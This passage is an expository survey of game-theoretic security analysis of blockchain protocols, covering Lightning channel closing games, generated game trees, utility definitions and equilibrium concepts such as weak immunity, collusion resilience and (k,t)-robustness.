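| Alice publishes an old split, Bob punishes her | −*a* | *a* − *f* + α |
| Alice publishes an old split, Bob ignores it | *d* + α − ε | −*d* + α |
| Alice proposes the fair split, Bob signs | α | α |
| Alice proposes the fair split, Bob closes alone with the latest split | α | α − ε |
| Alice proposes an unfair split, Bob signs | *c* + α | −*c* + α |
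| Nobody ever closes the channel | −*a* | −*b* |

Suppose Alice publishes the original split, which gives her 6 coins and Bob 4, and the fee is 1 coin. If Bob punishes her, he receives all 10 coins and pays 1, so he ends up with 3 more than the 6 he is owed. Alice loses her 4 coins. If he ignores the old split, she gains 2 coins and he loses 2.

The full tree has 221 nodes. A strategy profile specifies an action at every branching point, so even a tree of this size has trillions of profiles, as Rain and colleagues noted in a 2023 conference talk.

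The order of α, ε and ρ is fixed partly for convenience. Otherwise, an analyst would have to consider every possible ordering, and the number of orderings rises from 6 for three variables to more than 3.6 million for ten.

The assumption that waiting costs almost nothing also affects behaviour. Suppose waiting costs Bob 0.5 coins, and Alice proposes a split that deprives him of 0.3. He then loses less by signing than by closing alone. Rain and colleagues therefore expect Bob to accept unfair proposals more readily as the cost of waiting rises. He could also ignore the proposal in the hope that Alice will close alone and do the waiting herself.

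### Generating the tree from rules

People who draw large trees by hand tend to leave things out. Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols*, describe how to generate a tree with a program instead. They require three things of every model:

- Utilities are relative to what each player was assumed to have at the start. If Alice sends a payment through intermediaries, her utility is a small positive ρ and not minus the price, because she presumably gets something of equal value in return.
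- Players can do nothing at any turn, which the paper calls "ghosting". Users of a blockchain are pseudonymous and can disappear at any time.
- Every turn offers at least two actions, since a player with only one action has no choice to make.

The analyst then describes the protocol in a small modelling language based on Python. The description begins with the players and a "state", a record of everything that affects later moves or the final utilities. For the closing game, the state includes each player's balance, any proposals and signatures, and whether anybody has published a split or a revocation transaction. The analyst also writes rules for which actions are possible in each state, whose turn it is, when the game ends and what each player then receives. The program builds the tree by trying every possible action in every state it reaches.

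Utilities can contain symbols such as *f*, with constraints such as *f* > 0. This keeps the number of branches manageable. For example, someone could lock any of countless wrong amounts in a hashed timelock contract, but the model can represent them all as one action, with a symbol for the amount and a constraint that it differs from the correct one. The language exports the finished tree to a program that checks its security.

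The generated closing game took 265 lines of code and has 2,131 nodes, almost ten times as many as the tree drawn by hand. In some of the additional branches, Alice proposes a split and Bob responds with his own proposal, a move the hand-drawn tree implicitly ruled out. The omission did not change the security result, but confirming this required checking the larger tree.

Earlier models of payments through intermediaries made stronger assumptions. In one of them, players could only lock their money or refuse, and later unlock it or refuse, so they could not lock the wrong amount or pass the secret to somebody else. Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues included such deviations in a game with five players, but the tree was so large that they presented only part of it. The program can generate complete trees for fewer players, with 21,688 nodes for three players and 144,342,306 for four.

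The payment game still assumes that a player who knows the secret can share it with any group of others, but only once. The analyst also has to decide how many intermediaries there are and who goes first when several players could act at the same time. Rain and colleagues advise modellers to document all such decisions. Extensive form games of this type are also finite and have no chance events, and every player knows all previous moves.

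These limits are a problem when a protocol depends on market prices. Adding the market as a player would conflict with the definitions of security, because the market has no goals. The 2025 paper instead proposes conditional actions, which are available only if some outside condition holds. At each turn, the conditions must cover every possible case without overlapping, and the protocol must specify an honest action for each. The honest history then becomes a small tree that branches on these conditions.

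Conditional actions were developed mainly to model FAssets, a system of tokens that represent bitcoin and other currencies on the Flare blockchain. The tokens are backed by collateral, and if its value falls too far, the system gives holders an incentive to exchange their tokens for the collateral. The model has six players and 1,805,409 nodes, and took 4,300 lines of code.

### What should a utility count?

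The closing game counts the money in one channel. Miners and validators earn rewards repeatedly, which gives analysts more options. Avarikioti, Karakostas and colleagues (2026), in *Slow and Steady*, list the types of utility found in the literature:

| Utility | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Absolute reward | Coins received |
| Absolute profit | Coins received minus costs |
| Relative reward | The party's share of all rewards |
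| Relative profit | The party's share of all rewards minus its costs |
| Deposits and penalties | Losses such as slashing, besides any rewards |
| External rewards | Income from outside the protocol, such as bribes |

The choice between relative and absolute reward as the payoff matters for selfish mining. This strategy can raise a large pool's relative reward immediately, but it can raise the pool's absolute reward only after the puzzles become easier.

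In *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022) clearly show how changing the utility can reverse the conclusion about a protocol. They start with every party following the protocol and let parties switch, one at a time, to whichever strategy gives them the highest utility. The protocol is compliant if this process never leads any party to commit a specified infraction, such as failing to take part or producing conflicting blocks. Compliance is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium because it permits profitable deviations that the analyst considers harmless.

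A proof-of-stake blockchain can pay validators in proportion to their stake, regardless of how many blocks they produce. Karakostas and colleagues find that such a protocol is compliant if utility is reward alone, but not if utility is profit. Suppose the total reward is 1,000 coins, and a validator with 2% of the stake spends 3 coins on running its computers. As long as others keep the blockchain going, the validator receives 20 coins whether it works or not. Stopping work therefore leaves its reward unchanged but raises its profit from 17 to 20 coins.

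Penalties can have side effects that a simple utility function leaves out. A careful validator may keep a backup computer in case the main one fails. If both run at once by mistake, they may sign conflicting blocks, and the validator can lose its deposit. Karakostas and colleagues warn that fear of such accidents may lead validators to go without backups or not participate at all.

None of the utilities in the table includes spite, the wish to harm someone else at one's own expense. One relevant measure is the griefing factor, which is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's. Azouvi and Hicks trace it to a draft by Vitalik Buterin about Ethereum's move to proof of stake. Suppose an attacker values each coin the victim loses as much as *s* coins of their own. If the griefing factor is *G*, an attack that costs the attacker 1 coin costs the victim *G* coins, so it is worthwhile to the attacker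 if *sG* > 1. If *G* is 5, even a mildly spiteful attacker with *s* = 0.25 would go ahead. The closing game has no term for spite, so such attackers count as Byzantine in it.

Gains from outside the protocol are harder to estimate. The creator of a block can often profit by adding or reordering transactions, for example by buying an asset just before a customer's order raises its price. Researchers call this profit maximal extractable value (MEV). A protocol that is an equilibrium with only block rewards and fees may not be one once MEV is included. Avarikioti and colleagues examined more than 3 million Ethereum blocks from September 2022 to October 2023. The median MEV was about $85 per block, but the maximum was over $3.1 million. An analyst who assumed a typical gain would greatly underestimate the incentive to deviate in that most lucrative block.

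### Can analysts know what participants want?

A model includes only the gains that its author has thought of. Ford and Böhme argue in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) that, for this reason, the security of an open system cannot be based on rationality.

Suppose a cryptocurrency is secure as long as nobody is willing to attack it at a loss. Before attacking, an attacker can sell the currency short, which means borrowing coins, selling them and buying them back later to return them. If the price falls, the attacker keeps the difference. Say the attack costs $10 million within the system, but the resulting fall in price earns $30 million on the short sale. The attacker makes $20 million, yet looks Byzantine in a model that includes only gains and losses inside the system. The attack does not have to succeed every time, as long as it makes the currency more likely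 to fail than other traders believe.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Anyone can join the system without revealing who they are.
- Outsiders can raise funds comparable to the system's total value.
- Some behaviour that the designers ruled out as irrational would break the system, or at least make it more likely to fail.

If the last assumption were false, the system would be secure against Byzantine parties anyway. Ford and Böhme conclude that designers gain nothing by assuming rationality and should protect open systems against Byzantine behaviour instead.

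They describe their argument as a rough sketch and accept that it has exceptions. It does not apply to a closed group whose members can sue one another, and may not apply to a national currency whose users the police can identify. It does not rule out a system that attracts people with rewards and then relies on most of them to be honest. The attacker also needs the price to fall far enough. Monero's price barely moved during Qubic's campaign, although that campaign fell short of a takeover. The argument is weaker for a single payment channel than for a whole blockchain, because cheating Bob out of 2 coins would hardly affect the price of bitcoin.

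Azouvi and Hicks agree that rational players are harder to define than honest or Byzantine ones. Comparing a player's actions with the protocol shows whether the player is honest, but whether those actions are rational also depends on incentives outside the protocol. They suggest that the field needs evidence about how useful its existing models are more than it needs new ones, and point to the experiments behavioural economists use to test theories of rational choice.

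Modellers can reply that they don't need to know the exact amounts. The closing game represents them with symbols, so its results hold for every balance and fee that satisfies the stated conditions. Another reply is that the analysis need not rely on rationality alone. Rain and colleagues also test whether honest users can lose money when others behave arbitrarily, a test that does not depend on anyone's motives. They make no assumption about what proportion of users is honest or rational.

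Analysts can also include gains from outside the protocol. Karakostas and colleagues add changing exchange rates and rewards from successful attacks to their model, and estimate how large a penalty must be to discourage behaviour that helps an attacker.

These replies handle unknown amounts better than unknown kinds of gain. The closing game allows for any revocation fee *f* but has no variable for a bribe to the miners who are supposed to include the revocation transaction.

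## Which equilibrium concepts show that nobody gains by deviating?

Rain and colleagues judge a protocol's intended behaviour by two requirements. An honest party must not lose money, whatever the others do, and no party or group may gain by deviating. Nash equilibrium covers only the second requirement, and only for parties who deviate alone.

### Closing a channel in one move

The earlier channel-closing table is a reduced version of a game from *Game Theoretical Framework for Analyzing Blockchains Robustness* (Zappalà, Belotti and colleagues, 2021). In the full game, Alice and Bob can also do nothing. If this leaves the coins locked, each gets −1. As before, a payoff of 1 means receiving one's coins at once and 0 means having to wait.

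| | Bob: alone | Bob: together | Bob: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: alone** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice: together** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Alice: nothing** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Lightning's recommended profile, in which both parties close together, is a Nash equilibrium. But if Alice tries to close together and Bob does nothing, she gets −1. She can rule out a loss only by closing alone, which always gives her at least 0. The same is true for Bob, so the only safe profile is the one in which both close alone. As in the smaller table, that profile is not an equilibrium, so no cell of the table is both safe and an equilibrium.

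Zappalà and colleagues propose closing alone as an alternative protocol for people worried about Byzantine partners. Their summary of results also lists it as resistant to rational deviation, but the payoffs above contradict this.

The conflict comes partly from reducing the game to one move. In practice, if Bob doesn't sign, Alice can still close the channel alone, and then she only has to wait. The game tree by Rain and colleagues includes this option.

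### Weak immunity

The formulas below use σ[*S* → σ′] for the strategy profile in which the members of a group *S* switch to σ′ while everyone else keeps to σ. A profile σ is weakly immune if, for every party *p* and every σ′,

*u*ₚ(σ[everyone but *p* → σ′]) ≥ 0.

A party that follows σ then never ends below zero, whatever the others do. Zappalà and colleagues also define a version for at most *t* deviating parties. They introduced it because an older condition, *t*-immunity, had proved too strict. Under *t*-immunity, the remaining parties must do at least as well as if nobody had deviated:

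*u*ₚ(σ[*T* → τ]) ≥ *u*ₚ(σ), for every group *T* of at most *t* parties, every τ and every *p* outside *T*.

Opening a channel is weakly immune but not immune. Alice and Bob each get 1 if the channel opens and 0 if either refuses to sign. If Bob refuses, Alice loses nothing, but she doesn't get the 1 she would have received if the channel had opened. None of the protocols that Zappalà and colleagues examined was immune.

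Even the weaker condition is hard to meet, because any chance of a loss, however small, violates it. Bitcoin fails it for any number of deviating miners, since a small miner still has some chance of building a longer branch that undoes a payment.

### Deleting strategies that nobody would play

Some Nash equilibria rest on foolish strategies. In the closing table, Alice closing alone while Bob does nothing is an equilibrium, although Bob takes a pointless risk by doing nothing. To exclude such cases, analysts delete weakly dominated strategies. Strategy *s* weakly dominates strategy *d* for party *p* if

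*u*ₚ(σ[*p* → *s*]) ≥ *u*ₚ(σ[*p* → *d*]) for every σ, with > for at least one σ.

For Alice, closing together pays 1, 1 and −1 against Bob's three strategies, while doing nothing pays 1, −1 and −1. Closing together therefore weakly dominates doing nothing, and the same holds for Bob. The analyst deletes "nothing" for both and looks again, because a smaller table can contain new dominated strategies. Closing together now pays Alice 1 in either case, while closing alone pays ½ or 0, so closing alone goes too. Only the recommended profile survives. (Rain and colleagues stop after the first deletion and reach the same equilibrium.)

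Alice's only reason for closing alone was that Bob might do nothing. The first deletion removed that possibility by assuming that Bob is rational. The result therefore doesn't show that Alice is protected if Bob is irrational, so a protocol also needs weak immunity.

### Backward induction

Deletion works for games written as tables, but for game trees Rain and colleagues use subgame perfection instead. A profile σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, for every history *h*, the part of σ that applies after *h* is a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. In a finite tree, the analyst can find these equilibria by starting at the last moves, replacing each one with the outcome preferred by the player who makes it, and working back to the start.

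In the earlier example, Alice owns 4 coins and could publish an old split that gives her 2 more. With a fee of 1 coin, Bob does better by punishing her than by ignoring her. Alice foresees this and publishes the latest split.

Now suppose the fee is 7 coins. Punishing Alice would gain Bob her 4 coins but leave him 3 coins worse off, so he would rather ignore her and lose 2. Alice foresees this and publishes the old split. Yet the profile "Alice publishes the latest split, and Bob would punish an old one" is still a Nash equilibrium, because Alice gains nothing by cheating as long as she believes the threat, and Bob never has to carry it out. Game theorists call such a threat empty. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because punishing is not Bob's best move once Alice has cheated.

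An analyst could instead convert the tree into a table and delete dominated strategies, but this can remove rational behaviour. Rain and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game of up to four moves, with Alice's utility first:

1. Alice stops, which pays (2, 2), or continues.
2. Bob stops, which pays (3, 1), or continues.
3. Alice stops, which pays (1, 1), or continues.
4. Bob chooses between (0, 1) and (0, 2).

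Bob would choose (0, 2) at the end, so Alice would stop at step 3. At step 2, Bob therefore gets 1 whether he stops or continues. If he would stop, Alice should continue at step 1 and get 3. If he would continue, she should stop immediately and get 2. Both courses of play are subgame perfect.

In the table, however, continuing at step 2 weakly dominates stopping, because Bob would get 2 if Alice made the mistake of continuing at step 3. Deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore removes his option to stop, and with it the outcome (3, 1). But a rational Alice would not make that mistake, so Bob has no reason to prefer continuing.

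### Deviating in groups

Most analyses of rational consensus assume that participants act independently. *CoBRA* (2025), a paper on proof-of-stake blockchains, objects that validators often coordinate in pools and can profit from deviating together, for example by double-spending. Researchers have extended Nash equilibrium to groups in several ways, three of which are relevant here. Each applies to every group *S* and every joint deviation σ′.

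- **Strong Nash equilibrium:** at least one member of *S* does not gain, so *u*ₚ(σ) ≥ *u*ₚ(σ[*S* → σ′]) for some *p* in *S*. The group may include everybody.
- **Strong resilience:** no member of *S* gains, so the same inequality holds for all *p* in *S*. The group must be smaller than the whole.
- **Collusion resilience:** the members of *S* do not gain in total, so Σ *u*ₚ(σ) ≥ Σ *u*ₚ(σ[*S* → σ′]), summed over all *p* in *S*. The group must again be smaller than the whole.

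Rain and colleagues, who introduced collusion resilience, compare the three concepts in two three-player games. The first and third players can each follow the protocol or deviate, while the second has no choice. If both deviate, the payoffs are (5, 0, −2) in one game and (3, 0, −2) in the other. Otherwise, everyone gets 1.

In the game where the first player gets 5 by deviating, the third player loses by taking part, so honest play is a strong Nash equilibrium. But the two deviators receive 3 in total, compared with 2 for honest play. If the first player pays the third 3.5, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 1. Honest play is therefore not collusion resilient, even though it is a strong Nash equilibrium. The wormhole attack on Lightning has a similar structure, since one of the colluding intermediaries loses the whole payment unless its partner makes up the loss.

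In the game with the 3, the deviators receive only 1 in total, so no side payment can leave both better off than with honest play. Honest play is therefore collusion resilient, but it isn't strongly resilient, because deviating raises the first player's utility from 1 to 3. Rain and colleagues regard this failure of strong resilience as a false alarm.

They add a two-player game in which joint deviation gives payoffs of (2, 2) and every other outcome gives (1, 1). The table below shows which concepts honest play satisfies in each game.

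| Joint deviation pays | Strong Nash | Strongly resilient | Collusion resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, −2) | yes | no | no |
| (3, 0, −2) | yes | no | yes |
| (2, 2) | no | yes | yes |

Strong resilience implies collusion resilience, because a group's total payoff cannot rise if none of its members gains. There are no other implications among the three concepts, and each row rules out some of them. Zappalà and colleagues state that strong resilience implies strong Nash equilibrium, but the last row is a counterexample under their own definitions. Strong resilience extended to the group of all players would imply all three concepts. With only two players, strong resilience and collusion resilience both reduce to ordinary Nash equilibrium, so neither adds anything to the analysis of a single channel.

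Collusion resilience does not consider deviations by all players together. This is reasonable for a channel, where a deviation that benefits both Alice and Bob harms nobody in the game. It is riskier if the players are the validators of a blockchain and its users are not in the model. All the validators could then gain at the users' expense without violating collusion resilience.

### Who bears the loss?

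Whether the game with the 3 is a false alarm depends on how the group forms. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, defend the stricter rule that no member may gain, because one player may have hijacked other players' computers or threatened the others into helping. A hijacker who takes over the third player's computer gets 3 instead of 1 and does not care that its owner loses 3. Summing the utilities wrongly counts that loss as a deterrent.

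Summing the members' payoffs makes sense if one owner controls several identities, or if partners can share their gains reliably. Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, describe this as the more relaxed test but consider it suitable for proof of work, where each participant represents some amount of computing power and a coalition can therefore be treated as a single large miner.

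Sharing also requires trust. In the game with the 5, the third player loses 3 relative to honest play before receiving anything, and the first player could keep the money. Coalition-proof equilibrium, an older concept, therefore ignores deviations that would break down because some coalition members would want to deviate again. Abraham and colleagues count those deviations too, because they wanted their positive results to hold under the strongest definition.

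### One history, three strategies

Rain and colleagues call a strategy secure if it is weakly immune, practical (which in a game tree means subgame perfect) and collusion resilient. Many strategies can produce the same honest history, so they call that history secure if each property holds for at least one of those strategies, even if no single strategy has all three.

They argue that requiring a single strategy to have all three properties would be unnecessarily restrictive. An honest party follows the protocol by default, and a rational party follows it because it would not gain by deviating, alone or in a group. The two may have different plans for what to do after a deviation, as long as their plans agree when everyone follows the protocol.

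But those plans make deviating unprofitable. For example, in one game Alice can cheat, Bob can help her, and Carol can punish them both.

| Course of play | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice follows the protocol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cheats, Bob refuses to help | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cheats, Bob helps, Carol accepts it | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Alice cheats, Bob helps, Carol punishes them | −1 | −1 | −1 |

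By backward induction, Carol would accept losing 1, since she would lose more by punishing. Bob would refuse to help, so Alice follows the protocol. This strategy is practical. It is also weakly immune, because nobody who follows it can end with a negative payoff. But it is not collusion resilient, because Alice and Bob would together get 3 instead of 2 by colluding.

If Carol plans to punish instead, Alice and Bob would together get −2 by deviating, and no other group would gain either. That strategy is collusion resilient and produces the same honest history. The history therefore counts as secure, although a rational Carol would never carry out the punishment that deters Alice and Bob. Without it, they can split their 3 coins and both come out ahead.

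The definition is better justified with two players, because every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which for two players is the same as collusion resilience. One strategy can therefore serve both purposes. With three or more players, an analyst can avoid the problem by looking for a single strategy that is both practical and collusion resilient.

### Gains too small to matter

All these definitions compare utilities exactly, which is awkward for protocols that use cryptography. Anybody might guess a secret key and profit from it, so some deviation nearly always raises a party's expected utility by a tiny amount. An ε-Nash equilibrium tolerates gains up to a limit ε. As Avarikioti and colleagues write it, no party *p* may have a strategy *s* for which the inequality

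*u*ₚ(σ) ≥ *u*ₚ(σ[*p* → *s*]) − ε

fails. The limit has to suit the situation. A gain of 0.01 coins is trivial for one payment, but somebody who can repeat the deviation 10,000 times earns 100 coins.

Gradwohl and colleagues discuss a related concept, computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a negligible amount through any deviation that a computer could carry out in a reasonable time. In their example, Alice picks a number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it, using a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob gets 1 if he names the number and −1 otherwise. He would always win with unlimited computing power, but with a real computer he can hardly do better than guess. It is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium for Alice to choose at random and Bob to guess at random.

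Subgame perfection does not carry over so easily, because it requires Bob's strategy to be best after every message Alice might send. For any particular message, some program happens to contain the right answer and does better than guessing, so no realistic strategy can be best in all cases. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore propose threat-free Nash equilibrium, in which a party may respond imperfectly to a deviation as long as the equilibrium does not rest on an empty threat. If Bob's best response would hurt Alice anyway, she has no reason to deviate, and it does not matter that his planned response was worse for him.

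Kiayias and Stouka object to expected utility for another reason. Mining involves luck, so a deviation with the same average reward as complying may still have a real chance of a large gain. They require that, with overwhelming probability, a coalition gain no more than an insignificant amount by deviating. Rewards exist only as entries in a ledger, and participants may have different copies of it. Kiayias and Stouka therefore compare the coalition's best result from deviating, in the view of any honest participant, with its worst result from complying.

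By this test, Bitcoin with a fixed puzzle difficulty is an equilibrium against coalitions of up to *n* − 1 of the *n* participants if utility means absolute reward, with or without costs, but not if it means the coalition's share of all rewards. When the difficulty adjusts, as in the real Bitcoin, it is not an equilibrium under either measure. The result for absolute reward changes because selfish mining raises an attacker's income only after the difficulty adjusts.

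### Compliance

Compliance, the weaker standard by Karakostas and colleagues described earlier, can also disregard small gains. In the version that Avarikioti and colleagues use, a party changes its strategy only if it gains at least ε. The analyst defines the infraction with a predicate that equals 1 if a party commits it and 0 otherwise. The protocol is compliant if the predicate stays 0 in every profile that parties can reach through a series of such changes.

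If block creators can earn extra by reordering transactions, following the protocol is not an equilibrium. The protocol may still be compliant with respect to abstaining, if no sequence of profitable changes leads anyone to stop producing blocks.

An exact Nash equilibrium whose prescribed behaviour includes no infraction is automatically compliant, because no participant gains by making the first deviation. If a first deviation is profitable, the analyst must also check the deviations that could follow it. For example, reordering transactions might be harmless in itself but make it profitable to censor a competitor's transactions later. A compliance result also covers only the chosen infraction, so a protocol that is compliant with respect to abstaining may still reward censorship.

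### Coalitions and Byzantine parties together

The design of the backup system BAR-B assumed that rational nodes act alone and that the number of Byzantine nodes is limited. Abraham and colleagues wanted to allow for coalitions of rational participants while some others behave unexpectedly. They call a strategy profile *k*-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to *k* parties can gain when the coalition deviates. A 1-resilient profile is a Nash equilibrium, and a profile that is *k*-resilient for every *k* up to *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of parties, is strongly resilient.

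They test the concept on secret sharing, where *m* of *n* parties must pool their shares. In the first version of their protocol, a trusted mediator collects the shares and deals out new ones each round. With probability α the new shares encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode zero. The parties then show each other what they received, and if anyone holds back, all stop for good. A coalition of fewer than *m* parties cannot tell from its own shares whether the round is real. Withholding a share therefore gains it an advantage with probability α and loses it the secret with probability 1 − α. No member wants to try if

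α · *u*(best possible outcome) + (1 − α) · *u*(nobody learns it) ≤ *u*(everyone learns it).

If these utilities are 5, 0 and 1, α can be at most one fifth, and the parties need five rounds on average. When all *n* shares are necessary, the protocol withstands coalitions of up to *n* − 1. Abraham and colleagues then show how the parties can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. Their results also hold for two parties, whereas Halpern and Teague's method needed at least three.

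They also allow *t* parties to have any utilities. Some of these parties may be altruists who want more people to learn the secret, which can disrupt a protocol designed for selfish people.

The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* explains why resilience and immunity belong together. Resilience concerns the payoffs of the parties who deviate, while immunity concerns those of everyone else. The combined concept is (*k*, *t*)-robustness. A profile σ is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is *t*-immune and, for any coalition *K* of up to *k* rational parties, any separate group *T* of up to *t* Byzantine parties and any behaviour τ of that group, there is no σ′ for which

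*u*ₚ(σ[*T* → τ, *K* → σ′]) > *u*ₚ(σ[*T* → τ]) for every *p* in *K*.

In a (2, 1)-robust protocol, for example, no two rational parties can both gain by deviating together, even if a Byzantine party helps them. Requiring the two properties separately would not ensure this, since a deviation might benefit both rational parties only when the Byzantine party helps.

Papers define this term differently. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on consensus among rational players, distinguishes a plain version, which requires that some member of the coalition have no reason to join it, from a strong version, which requires that no member gain. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) allows gains of up to ε and lets the faulty parties join the coalition. TRAP, a consensus protocol for rational validators, also relies on this kind of robustness. Zappalà and colleagues use the term for a weaker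 pair of conditions, *k*-resilience and *t*-weak-immunity, which they check separately.

### The price of having no regrets

(*k*, *t*)-robustness resembles ex post equilibrium, which Kiayias and Stouka describe for networks where an adversary can choose the order of events. In an ex post equilibrium, a rational party has no reason to change its strategy even if it knows the adversary's choices. Similarly, under (*k*, *t*)-robustness, no coalition could have gained by acting differently, even if it had known who the Byzantine parties were and what they would do.

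*Regret-freedom isn't free* (Wong, Levy and colleagues, 2011) argues that few real systems can meet this standard. It uses the analogy of insuring a car against theft. The premium is wasted if nobody steals the car, but going without insurance is a mistake if somebody does, so neither choice is best in both cases. The choice gets no easier if an eccentric millionaire might give $1 million to people without insurance.

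Their formal version concerns what they call communication games. In these games, the parties can achieve something valuable only by communicating, and they must be able to achieve it despite up to *t* Byzantine parties. Sending or receiving a message lowers a party's payoff by γ. Sending one brings no immediate benefit, and a sender cannot prove on her own that she sent it. Wong and colleagues prove that no such game has a (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium in which anyone expects to benefit.

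The proof is short. Somebody has to send the first message, so suppose Alice sends it to Bob with probability α. If Bob is Byzantine and has crashed, he will never answer. Alice could have skipped the message without anybody else noticing, and would have saved αγ on average. So her strategy was not a best response to that failure.

Knowing only who the Byzantine parties are, or only how they will behave, does little to make an equilibrium possible. If everyone knows who they are but not how they will behave, an equilibrium can exist only if rational parties never communicate with them. No equilibrium exists at all if a Byzantine party might reward a message with more than the sender loses by sending it. If everyone knows how the Byzantine parties will behave but not who they are, an equilibrium is still impossible when that behaviour is to crash at the start.

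The theorem is consistent with the positive results by Abraham and colleagues, whose utilities depend only on outcomes such as who learns the secret, but it shows that those results rely on messages being free. Tolerating gains up to ε can also avoid the impossibility, provided ε covers everything a party might save by deviating. If each message costs 0.001 coins and a party may send 500 messages to someone who has crashed, ε must be at least 0.5 coins. That tolerance is acceptable when the parties handle thousands of coins, but not when only a small fee is at stake.

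### Acting on expectations

Wong and colleagues recommend modelling rational parties as acting on what they expect Byzantine parties to do. Byzantine parties may still do anything, but the analyst specifies how rational parties account for this. Clement, Napper and colleagues had already proposed in *A Theory of BAR Games* (2006) that a rational player's utility should include the possible presence of Byzantine players.

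Parties can assume the worst about Byzantine behavior, as the cautious nodes in BAR-B do. In a *t*-maximin equilibrium, they judge each strategy by the lowest utility it could give them when up to *t* parties are Byzantine. No coalition can deviate in a way that raises this minimum for one member without lowering it for another.

Wong and colleagues show that such equilibria exist in a repeated game where *n* parties send each other contributions. In each round, a party that receives contributions from *q* others gains *b*, and each message costs its sender and its recipient γ. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before. The strategy is to contribute to everyone who has never failed to contribute to you, and to stop altogether once more than *t* parties have failed you. Slighting even one rational party is then dangerous, because Byzantine parties may slight it too and push it over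 the limit. It stops contributing, which can cause the others to stop as well. No party gains by deviating alone if

*b*/γ ≥ [2(*n* − 1) − (1 − δ²)(*q* + *t*)] / δ².

With 10 parties, 2 of them Byzantine, *q* = 5 and δ = 0.9, the benefit has to be at least about 20.6 times the cost of a message.

The worst case may be rare, however, and a party that prepares only for it may forgo income. A party willing to take risks could prefer a deviation that is profitable in most cases. The second option is a Bayes equilibrium, in which parties assign probabilities to possible Byzantine behaviour and maximise their expected utility. Wong and colleagues give examples in which Byzantine parties crash at random, or send nothing at first and later impose the cost of receiving messages on anyone who has not contributed to them.

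With either option, the proof depends on describing rational parties' beliefs correctly. The conference version, *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* (2011), acknowledges that a strategy chosen this way avoids regret only to the extent that the expectations prove correct. In later work on such concepts, Laraki and co-authors define a BAR Nash equilibrium for games with Byzantine, altruistic and rational players, and prove that it exists in a large class of games. They apply it to validators who are tempted to let others check blocks for them.

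## Is the Lightning Network secure when its users are rational?

People have good reasons to close a Lightning channel honestly, as long as neither party's balance becomes too small. Payments through intermediaries are less secure. Rain and colleagues reached both conclusions by solving game trees, and they assumed that miners are honest. They tested whether honest play is weakly immune (nobody who follows it can lose money), practical (it survives backward induction) and collusion resilient (no group gains in total by deviating).

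### When closing a channel is safe

Alice owns *a* coins in the channel and Bob owns *b*. If Alice publishes an old split that gives her too many coins, Bob can pay the fee *f* for a revocation transaction and take the whole deposit. He then has *a* + *b* − *f* coins instead of his fair share *b*, so he loses nothing if *a* is at least *f*. Likewise, Alice loses nothing from Bob's cheating if *b* is at least *f*. Honest closing is therefore weakly immune if both balances are at least *f*.

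A rational Bob will punish Alice only if ignoring her would be worse. Ignoring her leaves him with *b* − *d*, so punishing is at least as good if

*a* + *b* − *f* ≥ *b* − *d*, or more simply *a* + *d* ≥ *f*.

Alice's balance in the old split is *a* + *d*. Bob pays *f* to collect those coins, so he profits if *a* + *d* is greater than *f*. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to cheat.

If *a* is at least *f*, then *a* + *d* is too. So if the parties make no further payments during closing, both honest ways of closing, alone and together, pass all three tests whenever both balances are at least *f*. Closing together saves Alice the wait for her coins, but Bob gets his immediately whether he signs her proposal or lets her close alone. Since he is indifferent, Alice may propose a joint closing because she expects him to sign, or close alone at once because she expects him to ignore her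 proposal.

### Why closing alone can stop being practical

The full game lets the parties make another payment after one of them has proposed to close. In this game, closing alone is still collusion resilient but no longer practical.

If Alice closes alone at once, she gets α − ε, where α is the benefit of closing and ε is the cost of waiting. She does better by first proposing the fair split. If Bob signs, she avoids the wait and gets α. If he ignores her, she can propose one more payment in her favour, which Bob will accept because each of them makes a small profit ρ from the trade behind it. She can then close alone with α − ε + ρ. No rational reply from Bob leaves her with less than that, so a rational Alice never begins by closing alone.

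Nobody loses any coins in this failure, because ρ is smaller than any amount of money. The failure can also happen only while the two still have a profitable trade to make. Once they have made every payment they want, Alice gains no ρ by delaying.

Closing together stays practical except when Alice proposes an unfair split and a later payment from Bob makes it fair. Bob then signs the split, and each of them gets α + ρ instead of α. This exception is harmless because they could have reached the same result by making the payment first and then closing honestly.

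Payments during closing also make the condition for punishment stricter. If Alice first pays Bob *p* coins and then publishes an old split that gives her *d* more than her new balance, Bob punishes her only if *a* − *p* + *d* is at least *f*.

### An example with a fee of 2 coins

Rain and colleagues illustrate the results with a channel that has a revocation fee of 2 and to which Alice and Bob each contribute 5 coins. Alice makes three payments, which change the split from (5, 5) to (3, 7), then to (1.8, 8.2) and finally to (1, 9). After each payment, she could publish the previous split. The table compares each outcome with the coins Alice and Bob own under the latest split.

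| Latest split | Alice publishes | Bob, if he punishes | Bob, if he ignores it | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | (5, 5) | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| (1.8, 8.2) | (3, 7) | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| (1, 9) | (1.8, 8.2) | −1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

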